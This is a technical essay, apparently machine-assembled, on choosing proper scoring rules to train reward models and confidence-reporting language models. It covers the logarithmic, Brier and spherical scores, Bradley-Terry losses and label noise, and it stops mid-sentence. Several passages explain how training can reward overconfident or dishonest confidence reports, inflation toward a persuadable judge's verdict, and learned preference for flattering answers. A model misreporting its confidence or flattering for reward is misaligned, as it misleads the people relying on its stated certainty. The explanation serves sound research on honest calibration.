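# Choosing a Proper Scoring Rule to Train Reward Models and Honest Reporters

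## How proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, and what they assume

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. For example, if a forecaster says there is a 70% chance of rain, the rule scores that forecast according to whether it rains. The rule is *proper* if no statement earns a higher average score than the forecaster's real belief, and *strictly proper* if every other statement earns a lower one. Meteorologists were the first to use such rules. Economists later used them to pay experimental subjects for their beliefs, and forecasting sites such as Metaculus use them to grade contributors. AI developers now use them to fit models that predict human judgements and to train language models to output confidence estimates.

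*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. He proposed a quadratic penalty, now called the Brier score. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956. The spherical score came from the social sciences in the 1960s.

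The *reporter* is the person or program that states the probability. Its belief is p, its report is q, and the report is honest when q = p. Every formula below treats the score as a reward, so a higher score is better, as in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005). Much of the recent literature instead treats a score as a penalty to minimise.

### Honesty on average

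For a yes-or-no event a scoring rule consists of two functions. S₁(q) is the score for the report q if the event happens, and S₀(q) is the score if it does not. A reporter with belief p therefore expects

p·S₁(q) + (1 − p)·S₀(q),

and the rule is strictly proper if, whatever p may be, this quantity has its only maximum at q = p.

Many natural-looking scoring rules do not reward honest probabilities. Suppose a rule gives a score of q when the event happens and 1 − q when it does not, where q is the reported probability. A reporter with belief 0.8 then expects 0.2 + 0.6q, which is largest at q = 1, so it does best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this linear score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". A common recipe for training language models uses the same score in expectation. It samples an answer from the model and gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and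 0 if it is wrong. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that spread probability over a list of options, points out that the expected reward is then the probability on the right option, and that it is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which deals with models of the same kind, predicts overconfidence from such a reward for this reason.

A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper, which means that an honest report maximizes the expected score but other reports can match it. For example, suppose a rule gives 1 point when the outcome that the reporter called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. A reporter that believes an outcome has probability 0.8 scores 0.8 on average whether it reports 0.8, 0.51 or 0.99, so the rule gives it no reason to choose the honest report over the other two.

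The logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules are all strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event they look like this:

| Rule | S₁(q), event happens | S₀(q), event does not happen | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) | −∞ to 0 |
| Brier (quadratic) | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −1 to 0 |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0 to 1 |

With more than two possible outcomes the report becomes a list of probabilities q₁, …, qₘ that sum to 1, and the belief a list p₁, …, pₘ of the same kind. Gneiting and Raftery give the general forms, together with the average loss from reporting q while believing p:

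| Rule | Score when outcome i happens | Expected loss from a misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln qᵢ | Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/qⱼ) |
| Brier | 2qᵢ − Σ qⱼ² − 1 | Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² |
| Spherical | qᵢ / √(Σ qⱼ²) | √(Σ pⱼ²) − Σ pⱼqⱼ / √(Σ qⱼ²) |

The logarithmic loss in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss used to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) remark in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The many-outcome Brier score, applied to two outcomes, is exactly twice the yes-or-no version in the first table, so published Brier figures may not be directly comparable. All the Brier numbers below use the yes-or-no version.

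### One convex curve behind every rule

A single method produces all of these formulas, although they look different. McCarthy found it, Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved it in a general and rigorous form. The method starts from the expected-score function G, where G(p) is the average score of an honest reporter with belief p. For the Brier rule, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that equals 0 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to −0.25 at p = 0.5, because even an honest forecaster scores badly on a coin toss. The logarithmic rule has G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the spherical rule has G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

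Given G, the two scores are

S₁(q) = G(q) + (1 − q)·G′(q) and S₀(q) = G(q) − q·G′(q),

where G′ is the slope of the curve. There is a picture that makes this obvious. Draw G over the interval from 0 to 1, pick a report q, and lay a straight line that just touches the curve there. The height of the line at the right-hand end is S₁(q), its height at the left-hand end is S₀(q), and its height above p is what a reporter with belief p expects from reporting q. Because the curve is bowl-shaped, the line runs below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The reporter can reach the curve only by touching it at its own belief.

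By the theorem, any strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule, and every strictly proper rule comes from such a G, apart from pathological cases with infinite scores in the wrong places. There are therefore infinitely many proper rules, and choosing one means choosing the shape of G.

The curvature of G, G″, determines how much expected score a reporter loses by misreporting. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, note that as the report q increases, S₁ rises at the rate (1 − q)·G″(q) and S₀ falls at the rate q·G″(q). Weighting the two by the reporter's belief p shows that the expected score changes at the rate (p − q)·G″(q). This rate is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, which is a second proof of propriety. For a small error, the expected loss is roughly ½·G″(p)·(p − q)².

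For the Brier rule, G″ is 2 at every probability, so the rule penalizes an error of a given size equally wherever it occurs. For the logarithmic rule, G″ is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at even odds, 6.25 at p = 0.8 and about 101 at p = 0.99, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. For the spherical rule, G″ instead falls from about 2.8 at even odds to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1.

If a reporter believes 0.8, an honest report earns 0.8 × (−0.04) + 0.2 × (−0.64) = −0.16 on average under the Brier rule. Reporting 0.7 instead earns 0.8 × (−0.09) + 0.2 × (−0.49) = −0.17, a loss of 0.010. The same misreport loses about 0.026 under the logarithmic rule and 0.011 under the spherical rule. A reporter that believes 0.99 and reports 0.999 is off by less than one percentage point, but it reports a one in a thousand chance of being wrong when it believes the chance is one in a hundred. The expected loss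 is 0.014 under the logarithmic rule, 0.00008 under the Brier rule and 0.00004 under the spherical rule.

The raw figures are not quite comparable, since anyone can stretch a rule without spoiling it. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant, or adding a fixed amount for each outcome, leaves the best report where it was. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, proposes a common scale on which certainty in the right answer earns 1 and a report of complete ignorance (0.5, for a yes-or-no event) earns 0. Converting the two mistakes to that scale gives the last two columns here:

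| Rule | 0.8 reported as 0.7 | 0.99 reported as 0.999 | 0.8 as 0.7, Bickel's scale | 0.99 as 0.999, Bickel's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.00008 | 0.040 | 0.0003 |
| Spherical | 0.011 | 0.00004 | 0.036 | 0.0001 |

On a common scale, the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules give nearly the same loss for a moderate mistake. They differ most at the extremes, where the logarithmic loss is about sixty times the Brier loss and well over a hundred times the spherical loss.

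### A model fitted to labels and an agent paid for its report

Developers use proper scoring rules for two rather different jobs, and the reasons for preferring one rule to another differ between them.

One use of proper scoring rules is to fit a reward model. A reward model predicts which outputs people or an automatic checker will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training another model. The developers start with recorded labels, such as which of two answers an annotator preferred or whether a checker passed a proof. The model gives each label a probability, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the average score. Gneiting and Raftery treat this as ordinary statistical estimation. If some setting of the parameters matches the true probabilities, maximising the mean of any strictly proper score should lead to that setting as the data grow. Maximum likelihood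 is the special case that uses the logarithmic score.

Such a model is *risk-neutral* because the optimiser maximises its average score. Its predictions also cannot affect the labels, which were recorded beforehand. The choice of rule is therefore a statistical question. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, every strictly proper rule would select the same model. Real reward models meet neither condition. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the rules then behave differently on finite samples, and that they can rank two imperfect models in opposite orders however much data there is.

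The direction of the difference is known for simple cases. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the true frequency is 0.8, and one model predicts 0.7 while another predicts 0.9. The Brier loss is 0.010 for both. The logarithmic loss is 0.026 for the cautious model and 0.044 for the overconfident one, while the spherical losses are 0.011 and 0.007. A model that has to be wrong somewhere will therefore tend to be too cautious if developers train it with the logarithmic score, and overconfident if they use the spherical score.

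*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared the logarithmic and Brier losses by training two classifiers, from the same starting model, to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. The answers were to questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. On new HotpotQA questions, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.07 with the logarithmic loss and 0.09 with the Brier loss. Averaged over six other datasets, the corresponding errors were 0.24 and 0.33. One pair of classifiers cannot settle which loss is better, but the results suggest that the choice matters more when a model is used on data unlike its training data.

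The other job is to train an agent that states a probability and receives a reward for it. Damani and colleagues also did this. Their language model reasons about a question, writes an answer and adds a confidence between 0 and 1, and the reward includes a Brier score for the confidence. Reporting a confidence is an action here, so choosing a scoring rule is a question of incentives as well as statistics. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that gets more reward more frequent, so if some dishonest way of reporting gets more reward than honesty, training will strengthen it.

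A model's incentives start to matter when its behaviour can affect something besides the probabilities it reports, such as the answer it is grading, the event it is predicting or the questions that come afterwards. An agent that can change only those probabilities is, for practical purposes, a fitted model, even if it is trained by reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a scheme in which a model spreads probability over several options, samples one of them, and receives 1 minus that option's probability if it was right, or 0 minus that probability if it was wrong. The paper observes that, on average, the resulting update follows half the gradient of the Brier score. When the labels are known, fitting the Brier score directly leads to the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is needed when the developers see only the result of the action taken.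 For example, routing a message to one department shows whether that department was the right one, but not which other would have been. *SanSi* compares training by such a reward with ordinary supervised training. In three runs of each, the accuracies were within a percentage point of one another, and the calibration error was somewhat lower with the reward.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

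The proof of propriety is short because it relies on strong simplifying assumptions, which Armantier and Treich state unusually explicitly. They define a proper rule as one under which a *risk-neutral* agent tells the truth, and they assume that the agent's income depends only on the score and that the probability is fixed and the agent cannot influence it.

Risk neutrality is the condition that people most plainly violate. Bickel states it as the assumption that the reporter's utility is linear in the score. If losses hurt more than equal gains please, the reporter will usually shade its report towards even odds. Savage noted that large payments make an expert think hard but also make the nonlinearity of the expert's utility matter more, and he hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. He discussed this in the last section of his 1971 paper, on the practical side of eliciting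 probabilities. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006) quotes that section at length, with a commentary in Japanese.

A reporter should also have no *stake* in the event, meaning no gain or loss that depends on it apart from the score. For example, someone forecasting a stock index may well own shares. A fixed stake distorts the report only if another condition also fails, because the reporter is risk-averse or can influence the event. If a risk-neutral reporter that can't influence the event will receive a bonus b when it happens, its expected income rises by p·b whatever it reports, so its best report is still p.

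Proper scoring rules assume that the reporter cannot influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues examine what happens when it can, as when a published forecast of a bank run sends depositors to the bank. Savage had noticed a related problem, in which the report determines whether anyone observes the outcome. If an oil company asks a geologist how much a well would yield and doesn't drill because the answer is pessimistic, it never learns the yield and so cannot score the answer. Savage thought this difficulty arose wherever people seek opinions in order to act on them. For example, nobody learns how an operation would have gone if the surgeon advised against it, or how a rejected student would have done.

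Proper scoring rules also assume *myopia*, meaning that the reporter chooses the best report for the current question and takes later questions as given. Professional experts rarely do this. Savage remarked that they want to appear worthy of being kept on and promoted, which need not coincide with being worthy of it, and he thought this complicated every use of scoring rules with professionals. If an expert suspects that the client marks down all optimistic forecasts, the expert will inflate them in advance, the client will mark them down further, and the two are, in Savage's phrase, "on the escalator to perdition". Propriety can also be lost when scores are normalized, as in the skill scores that weather services often publish, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that these ratios are generally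 improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier skill score the gain from hedging fades as the number of forecasts grows.

The last condition is that somebody has to judge the outcome correctly. It is easy to miss because it hardly ever fails in weather forecasting, where people rarely dispute whether it rained. The correctness of an essay, a proof or a medical answer is much more open to dispute, and the formula always uses somebody's verdict on it. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this dependence by splitting the reward into a pair of score functions and a separate evaluator that decides which of the two applies. Propriety depends only on the score functions. Under a strictly proper reward, the best confidence to state is therefore the expected value of the label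 "valid", as *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and, because it can be persuaded, 20% of wrong ones. A model that believes its answer is right with probability 0.8 maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability of a pass, which is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. On a hard question where it gives itself a 0.1 chance of being right, the best report is 0.27, nearly three times its real belief. These figures are the same under every strictly proper rule, because all such rules elicit the probability of the judge's verdict. In the HotpotQA experiment, the judge was an exact string comparison, so the confidence that Damani and colleagues trained is, strictly speaking, the probability of matching the reference answer letter for letter. Similarly, a reward model's labels record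 what annotators chose, so if annotators tend to choose the more flattering answer, a perfectly calibrated reward model will predict that preference.

All of this assumes that the reporter has a belief to report honestly, and Oesterheld and colleagues list this as an assumption for language models. Damani and colleagues add that once a model has written its answer, whether the answer passes the check is already settled, so the objective probability that it passes is either 0 or 1. At best, the rule can elicit the uncertainty that comes from the reporter's limited information and computing time.

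If all these conditions held, it would not matter which proper rule was used. Savage argued that an ideal subject gives the same answers under every proper rule, even one that pays next to nothing, so any reason for preferring one rule must lie in the "departures of actual subjects from the ideal". Machete quoted this remark four decades later and found that comparisons of scoring rules had mostly ignored it. Savage doubted that the formula would make much difference to reasonably sophisticated people, who need only understand that honest reporting is in their interest and then report honestly. But he made an exception for effort. If a contract on a football match pays almost nothing when the match is drawn, the forecaster has little reason to think carefully about draws. This is a problem if the questioner wants the probability of a draw, but not if they only want to know which side is stronger.

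## The case for the logarithmic score, the default for reward models

Developers fit most reward models with the logarithmic score, usually called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. This is partly custom, because maximum likelihood was the standard statistical method long before anyone trained a reward model. But when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is also the only strictly proper rule, up to scaling and added constants, that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

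### A score that depends only on what happened

A scoring rule is *local* if the score depends only on the probability the reporter gave to the outcome that happened. Bickel credits Shuford and colleagues with proving in 1966 that the logarithmic rule is the only proper local rule when there are more than two outcomes.

Let s(q) be the score for having given probability q to the outcome that happened. If an honest report maximizes the expected score Σ pⱼ·s(qⱼ), then pⱼ·s′(pⱼ) must be equal for all outcomes, since otherwise the reporter could gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another. With three or more outcomes, any two probabilities x and y that add up to less than 1 can occur in the same belief, so x·s′(x) = y·s′(y) for all such pairs. If x and y are too large to occur together, each can still occur with the same very small probability z, so x·s′(x) and y·s′(y) both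 equal z·s′(z). Therefore x·s′(x) is the same constant A for every x, which means s′(x) = A/x and s(x) is A·ln x plus a constant. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form, in which the added constant may differ from one outcome to another.

The argument fails with two outcomes, because x then only ever occurs together with 1 − x. Every yes-or-no rule is trivially local, since q also fixes the probability of the other outcome. So locality is a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule for reports over three or more options, but not for a reward model that compares two answers at a time.

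Suppose two forecasters answer a question with four options, and the first option turns out to be true. (The Brier scores here use the many-outcome version.)

| Report | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0) | −0.51 | −0.32 | 0.83 |
| (0.57, 0.143, 0.143, 0.143) | −0.56 | −0.25 | 0.92 |

The first forecaster gave the truth more probability but gets the lower score under the Brier and spherical rules. Both formulas contain Σ qⱼ², which is larger when the remaining probability is all on a single wrong option. The rules are still proper, but the reversal is a problem when someone uses the scores to rank forecasters.

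Bickel measured how much this matters using data from a graduate course in decision analysis at Stanford. The midterm exam has 15 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Students assign a probability to every option and receive a logarithmic score. He rescored the answers of 1,030 students from five years with the Brier and spherical rules. Over a whole exam the rankings hardly changed, with a rank correlation with the logarithmic ranking of 0.991 for the Brier rule and 0.992 for the spherical rule. On single questions the correlations fell as low as 0.906 for Brier and 0.974 for spherical. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size under the Brier rule. On another, more than a quarter of the class would have been involved in cases where a student who put less probability on the right answer did at least as well as one who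 put more. Such cases occurred on every question in every year.

Bickel concludes that exams should use the logarithmic rule, and his data support this for individual questions. Most of the effect averaged out over fifteen questions, so the argument is weaker for a test with hundreds. He also notes that none of the three rules is proper if students care about their rank instead of their score.

### Likelihoods and sequences of tokens

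The logarithmic score is also the only one of the three whose totals can be read directly as evidence. A forecaster's total is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole series of outcomes, if each forecast took the earlier outcomes into account. The difference between two forecasters' totals is then the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds favouring one over the other. If their totals are −5 and −7, the factor is e², or about 7.4, so someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now give the first a weight of 88%. Bickel, citing Winkler, says that no other scoring rule is consistent with this way of weighting experts.

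The logarithmic score also appeals to statisticians because optimizing it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel note that maximum likelihood is asymptotically optimal under fairly mild conditions, so with enough data no other scoring rule estimates the parameters more precisely. Because this result assumes that the model can match the truth exactly, it is only suggestive for reward models.

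The logarithm also turns products into sums, which is convenient for language models. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it, so the logarithmic score of the text is the sum of the scores of its tokens. Scoring the text as a whole by the Brier or spherical rule would require the squared probability of every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

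Shao and colleagues avoid this by applying the Brier or spherical rule separately at each token. Their version is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every conditional probability right also gets the probability of the whole text right. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train small language models with a Brier score in the same way in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. However, the token scores don't add up to the Brier score of the whole text. Their sum also depends on how the text is split into tokens, whereas the logarithmic total depends only on the probability of the whole text.

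### The score inside a Bradley–Terry reward model

A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer an annotator preferred. The model gives each answer a number r, its reward. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two such numbers into a probability that answer a beats answer b:

q = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

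The function σ is called the sigmoid. The predicted probability depends only on the gap d = r_a − r_b, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the training loss by maximum likelihood. For each pair, the loss is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the logarithmic score of the prediction with its sign reversed. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this the default objective for reward models trained on pairs. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that minimising the loss moves the predicted win probabilities towards the rates at which annotators preferred each answer.

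Lambert warns that maximising the average probability of the chosen answer, without the logarithm, would be a different objective. That objective is the improper linear score from the previous section. He also describes reward models that predict whether an answer, or one step of it, is correct. These also generally use the logarithmic score, in its yes-or-no form.

### Why the gradient does not fade

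For pairwise reward models the best argument concerns the gradient, the quantity that tells the optimiser how far to move. Let y be 1 if the annotator preferred answer a and 0 otherwise. The logarithmic loss is −y·ln q − (1 − y)·ln(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is (q − y)/(q(1 − q)). The slope of the sigmoid, dq/dd, is q(1 − q). By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the gap is the product of the two:

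- logarithmic: q − y
- Brier: 2(q − y)·q(1 − q)

The Brier loss is (q − y)², and its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − y), so the sigmoid's slope, q(1 − q), remains as a factor in the gradient with respect to the logit. For any proper rule, that gradient is (q − y)·G″(q)·q(1 − q), where G is the expected-score function from the previous section. Only the logarithmic rule has curvature G″(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which exactly cancels the slope.

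Suppose the annotator preferred a. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards:

| Model's probability for a | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

The gradient of the logarithmic loss grows as the model becomes more wrong. The gradient of the Brier loss is largest when q, the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice, is one third. It shrinks as q falls further, so a model that is confidently wrong hardly learns from the pair. At q = 0.01 the logarithmic gradient is about fifty times as large. A higher learning rate cannot fix this, because it would also enlarge the steps on all the other pairs. The logarithmic loss is also convex in the reward gap, while the Brier loss has a nearly flat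 region where an optimiser can stall. The shrinking Brier gradient is an advantage, though, when the model is right and the annotator clicked the wrong button.

The optimiser multiplies the factor q − y by the sensitivity of the gap to the model's parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this factor as a weight of 1 − σ(gap) on each pair. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the sensitivity depends on how differently the model represents the two answers. When a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have similar representations, their gradients nearly cancel and the update is weak, even if the model ranks them wrongly. Changing the scoring rule would not fix this, because the sensitivity multiplies the gradient of every rule.

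Some developers want even more emphasis on hard pairs. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies the logarithmic loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability of the preferred answer, to reduce the weight of pairs the model already gets right. This "focal" loss is not proper. With γ = 2, if 80% of annotators prefer an answer, the loss is smallest when the model predicts about 63%. The model would still rank the answers correctly, but its probabilities would be too close to 50%.

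### When all the annotators agree

If a fraction f of annotators prefer answer a, the best-fitting gap is ln(f/(1 − f)), which is 1.4 when 80% prefer it, 4.6 when 99% do, and infinite when everyone does. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with a dataset of one comparison, where minimising the loss means making the sigmoid as large as possible. Many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous, and a flexible enough model can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps. The inflated gaps carry over into the next stage of training, which uses r as its reward.

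*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models. It would happen under any strictly proper rule, not just the logarithmic score, because every such rule has its optimum at q = 1 when all the labels agree, and the sigmoid reaches 1 only at an infinite gap. The rules differ in how fast the gap grows. If nothing else restrains it, after a long time t of steady gradient descent the gap grows roughly as ln t under the logarithmic loss and half as fast under the Brier loss.

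The remedies either change the target or stop training before the model reaches it. Lambert reports that developers usually pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* adds a penalty for moving too far from a prior distribution, and proves that the best probability then lies strictly between 0 and 1. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with, for example, 0.95, which makes the best gap ln 19, or about 2.9.

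The severity of the logarithmic score is useful with label smoothing. Shao and colleagues consider 100 options where the first is certain, and smoothing sets the target at 0.901 for the first option and 0.001 for each of the others. A model that ignores the smoothing and reports certainty has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity. Its expected Brier score is 0.8020, against a maximum of 0.8119, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010, against a maximum of 0.9011. In their experiments, the bounded rules sometimes failed to produce the smoothing, so they had to add a logarithmic term for options whose probability had fallen below the target.

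### Reward models trained with other losses

Recent comparisons show no large advantage for any one loss. *VRM* (2026) trained a reward model with a Kullback–Leibler loss, a squared-error loss and a ranking loss, and found very similar accuracy and speed of convergence. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) compared five losses for a small reward model that takes a language model's internal states as input. Cross-entropy had the highest average accuracy, but two others came close and sometimes beat it.

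The largest difference appears in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), where models trained by regression outperformed Bradley–Terry models by a wide margin, though the gap was much smaller with stronger base models. Regression and Bradley–Terry training also need data in different formats, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that if a model's scores have a small squared error, the pairwise probabilities computed from them are also nearly right. This is a reason to expect the two methods to agree when both work well.

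All these studies except the last mainly compare accuracy, which can be high even when a model's probabilities are badly distorted. Damani and colleagues' comparison of HotpotQA classifiers is more informative because it used the same data for each classifier and measured calibration. The logarithmic loss did better in that comparison.

Developers who need the probabilities themselves have nevertheless moved towards the Brier score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to reproduce the share of annotators who prefer each answer, and trains on those shares with a squared error. Its formula allows any proper loss, so the logarithmic score would have had the same target. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a small model that chooses between options, uses a weighted average of cross-entropy and the Brier score because the Brier score limits the penalty for rare confident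 errors. This average is strictly proper and keeps some of the logarithmic gradient when the model is confidently wrong, but any weight on cross-entropy, however small, leaves the penalty unbounded.

### The missing lower limit

The usual objection to the logarithmic score is that it has no lower limit. A forecaster that gave a probability of 0.001 to what happened loses 6.9, about as much as it would lose on ten outcomes to which it gave even odds. One that gave 0 loses an infinite amount and can never recover. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018), on teaching people to forecast, argues that this makes the score unsuitable for beginners, who will sometimes predict very badly and need to be able to recover. It also suggests that a few disastrous scores could make learners afraid of being confident.

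The unlimited penalty is correct as a matter of evidence. If a forecaster assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens, no run of later successes should restore a Bayesian's trust in it. The lack of a limit also does little harm to a fitted reward model. A finite gap between two rewards never produces a probability of exactly 0, and when the model is badly wrong, its loss grows only in proportion to the gap. The gradient with respect to the gap never exceeds 1, so a single mislabelled pair has limited influence on each step. Bickel calculates that the logarithmic rule often causes the least distortion even among risk-averse reporters, despite its unlimited loss.

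The lack of a lower limit is a much more serious problem for an agent that writes its probability as text. The agent can write "0%" for something that turns out to be true, and a reward of minus infinity would make the training update meaningless. The lack of a limit also causes trouble when developers add the score to a reward for correct answers, because an answer that is certain to be wrong can then have a higher expected reward than one with an even chance of being right.

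The usual repair is to put a floor under the score by computing, for example, ln max(q, 0.001) in place of ln q, so that no score falls below −6.9. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to search for news and forecast events, proves that the resulting rule is no longer proper. Suppose the reporter believes that an event has probability 0.9995. An honest report scores ln 0.9995, or about −0.0005, if the event happens and −6.9 if it doesn't. Claiming certainty raises the first score to 0 and leaves the second at −6.9, so the reporter can expect a slightly higher score by exaggerating.

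The gain here is only 0.0005, but the problem also affects reporters whose doubt is somewhat larger than the floor. A reporter gains by claiming certainty whenever its doubt is less than about e times the floor, which is 0.27% for a floor of 0.001 and about 2.7% for a floor of 0.01.

The distortion is much larger when there are many options. If a reporter believes that one option has probability 0.9505 and that each of 99 others has probability 0.0005, all 99 lie below the floor, so reporting them as zero doesn't lower its score. The reporter then does best by reporting certainty, even though it believes it has a 5% chance of being wrong. This raises its expected score by 0.048, about a hundred times as much as before.

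Ye and colleagues used the Brier score, which needs no floor, for their main experiments. For yes-or-no events, one can also keep the logarithmic score by limiting the report at both ends, so that anything above 0.999 counts as 0.999 and anything below 0.001 as 0.001. Claiming certainty then scores the same as reporting the nearest limit. The honest report is the only best one when the forecaster's true probability lies between the limits, and otherwise it ties for best with every other report beyond the same limit.

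## The case for bounded scores: Brier and spherical

The Brier and spherical scores both have a worst value, which limits the penalty for any single answer. The best reason to want this limit is that labels are sometimes wrong. If an annotator clicks the wrong button or a checker rejects a correct proof, the scoring rule penalizes the model for being right, but only up to that limit.

### What one wrong label costs

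Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, but the recorded label is the opposite answer. The table shows how far the model then falls short of a perfect score, in raw units and on Bickel's common scale.

| Rule | Report 0.999 | Report 0.999999 | 0.999, Bickel's scale | 0.999999, Bickel's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.9 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Brier | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
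| Spherical | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In raw figures, the logarithmic loss is seven times as large as the other two, but much of that gap comes from the units. On the common scale, it is two and a half to three times as large. More importantly, the logarithmic loss keeps growing as the model becomes more confident, while the other two have almost reached their limits.

Under every strictly proper rule, bounded or not, the best prediction is the probability of the recorded label. The bound matters because real models can't match that probability exactly and flexible ones memorize individual labeling mistakes. The Brier gradient shrinks when the model confidently disagrees with a label, which limits this memorizing but also slows the correction of the model's own confident errors.

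### Experiments with noisy labels

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares losses on training data in which a known share of the labels is wrong. These are the accuracies, in per cent, when the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes:

| Share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Balanced quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
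| None | 90.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 74.8 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| 40% | 58.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |
| 60% | 38.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 |

Cross-entropy is the logarithmic loss. Generalized cross-entropy is a bounded variant, (1 − q^γ)/γ, where q is the probability given to the recorded label and γ lies between 0 and 1. The paper proposes the third loss, balanced quadratic loss. Even when 40% of the labels are wrong, the correct class is still the most frequent label, so a model that had learned the label frequencies would still predict it. The fall to 58% must therefore come largely from memorizing individual wrong labels.

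The advantage nearly disappears when the mistakes are systematic, with one class regularly labeled as another. With 20% of labels wrong in this way, generalized cross-entropy scores 85.6% and ordinary cross-entropy 83.2%. With 40% wrong, ordinary cross-entropy is slightly ahead, at 73.6% against 72.8%. This is a serious limitation for reward models, since annotators who prefer longer or more flattering answers make systematic mistakes.

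These experiments also measure accuracy rather than whether the predicted probabilities are honest, and the bounded losses that do well in them are not proper. Generalized cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the recorded label, so by the locality theorem it can't be proper for three or more classes. It isn't proper for two classes either, since with γ = 0.7, a common choice, a model does best by predicting 99% for an outcome that happens 80% of the time. The balanced quadratic loss belongs to a family of losses that a model minimizes by putting all the probability on the most frequent label.

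There is a mathematical reason why the most robust losses are improper. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) recalls earlier proofs that a loss resists label noise if it is *symmetric*, which means that the losses for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C whatever the model predicts. Suppose a share η of labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly. If the model's loss on the true label is L, its average loss on the recorded label is

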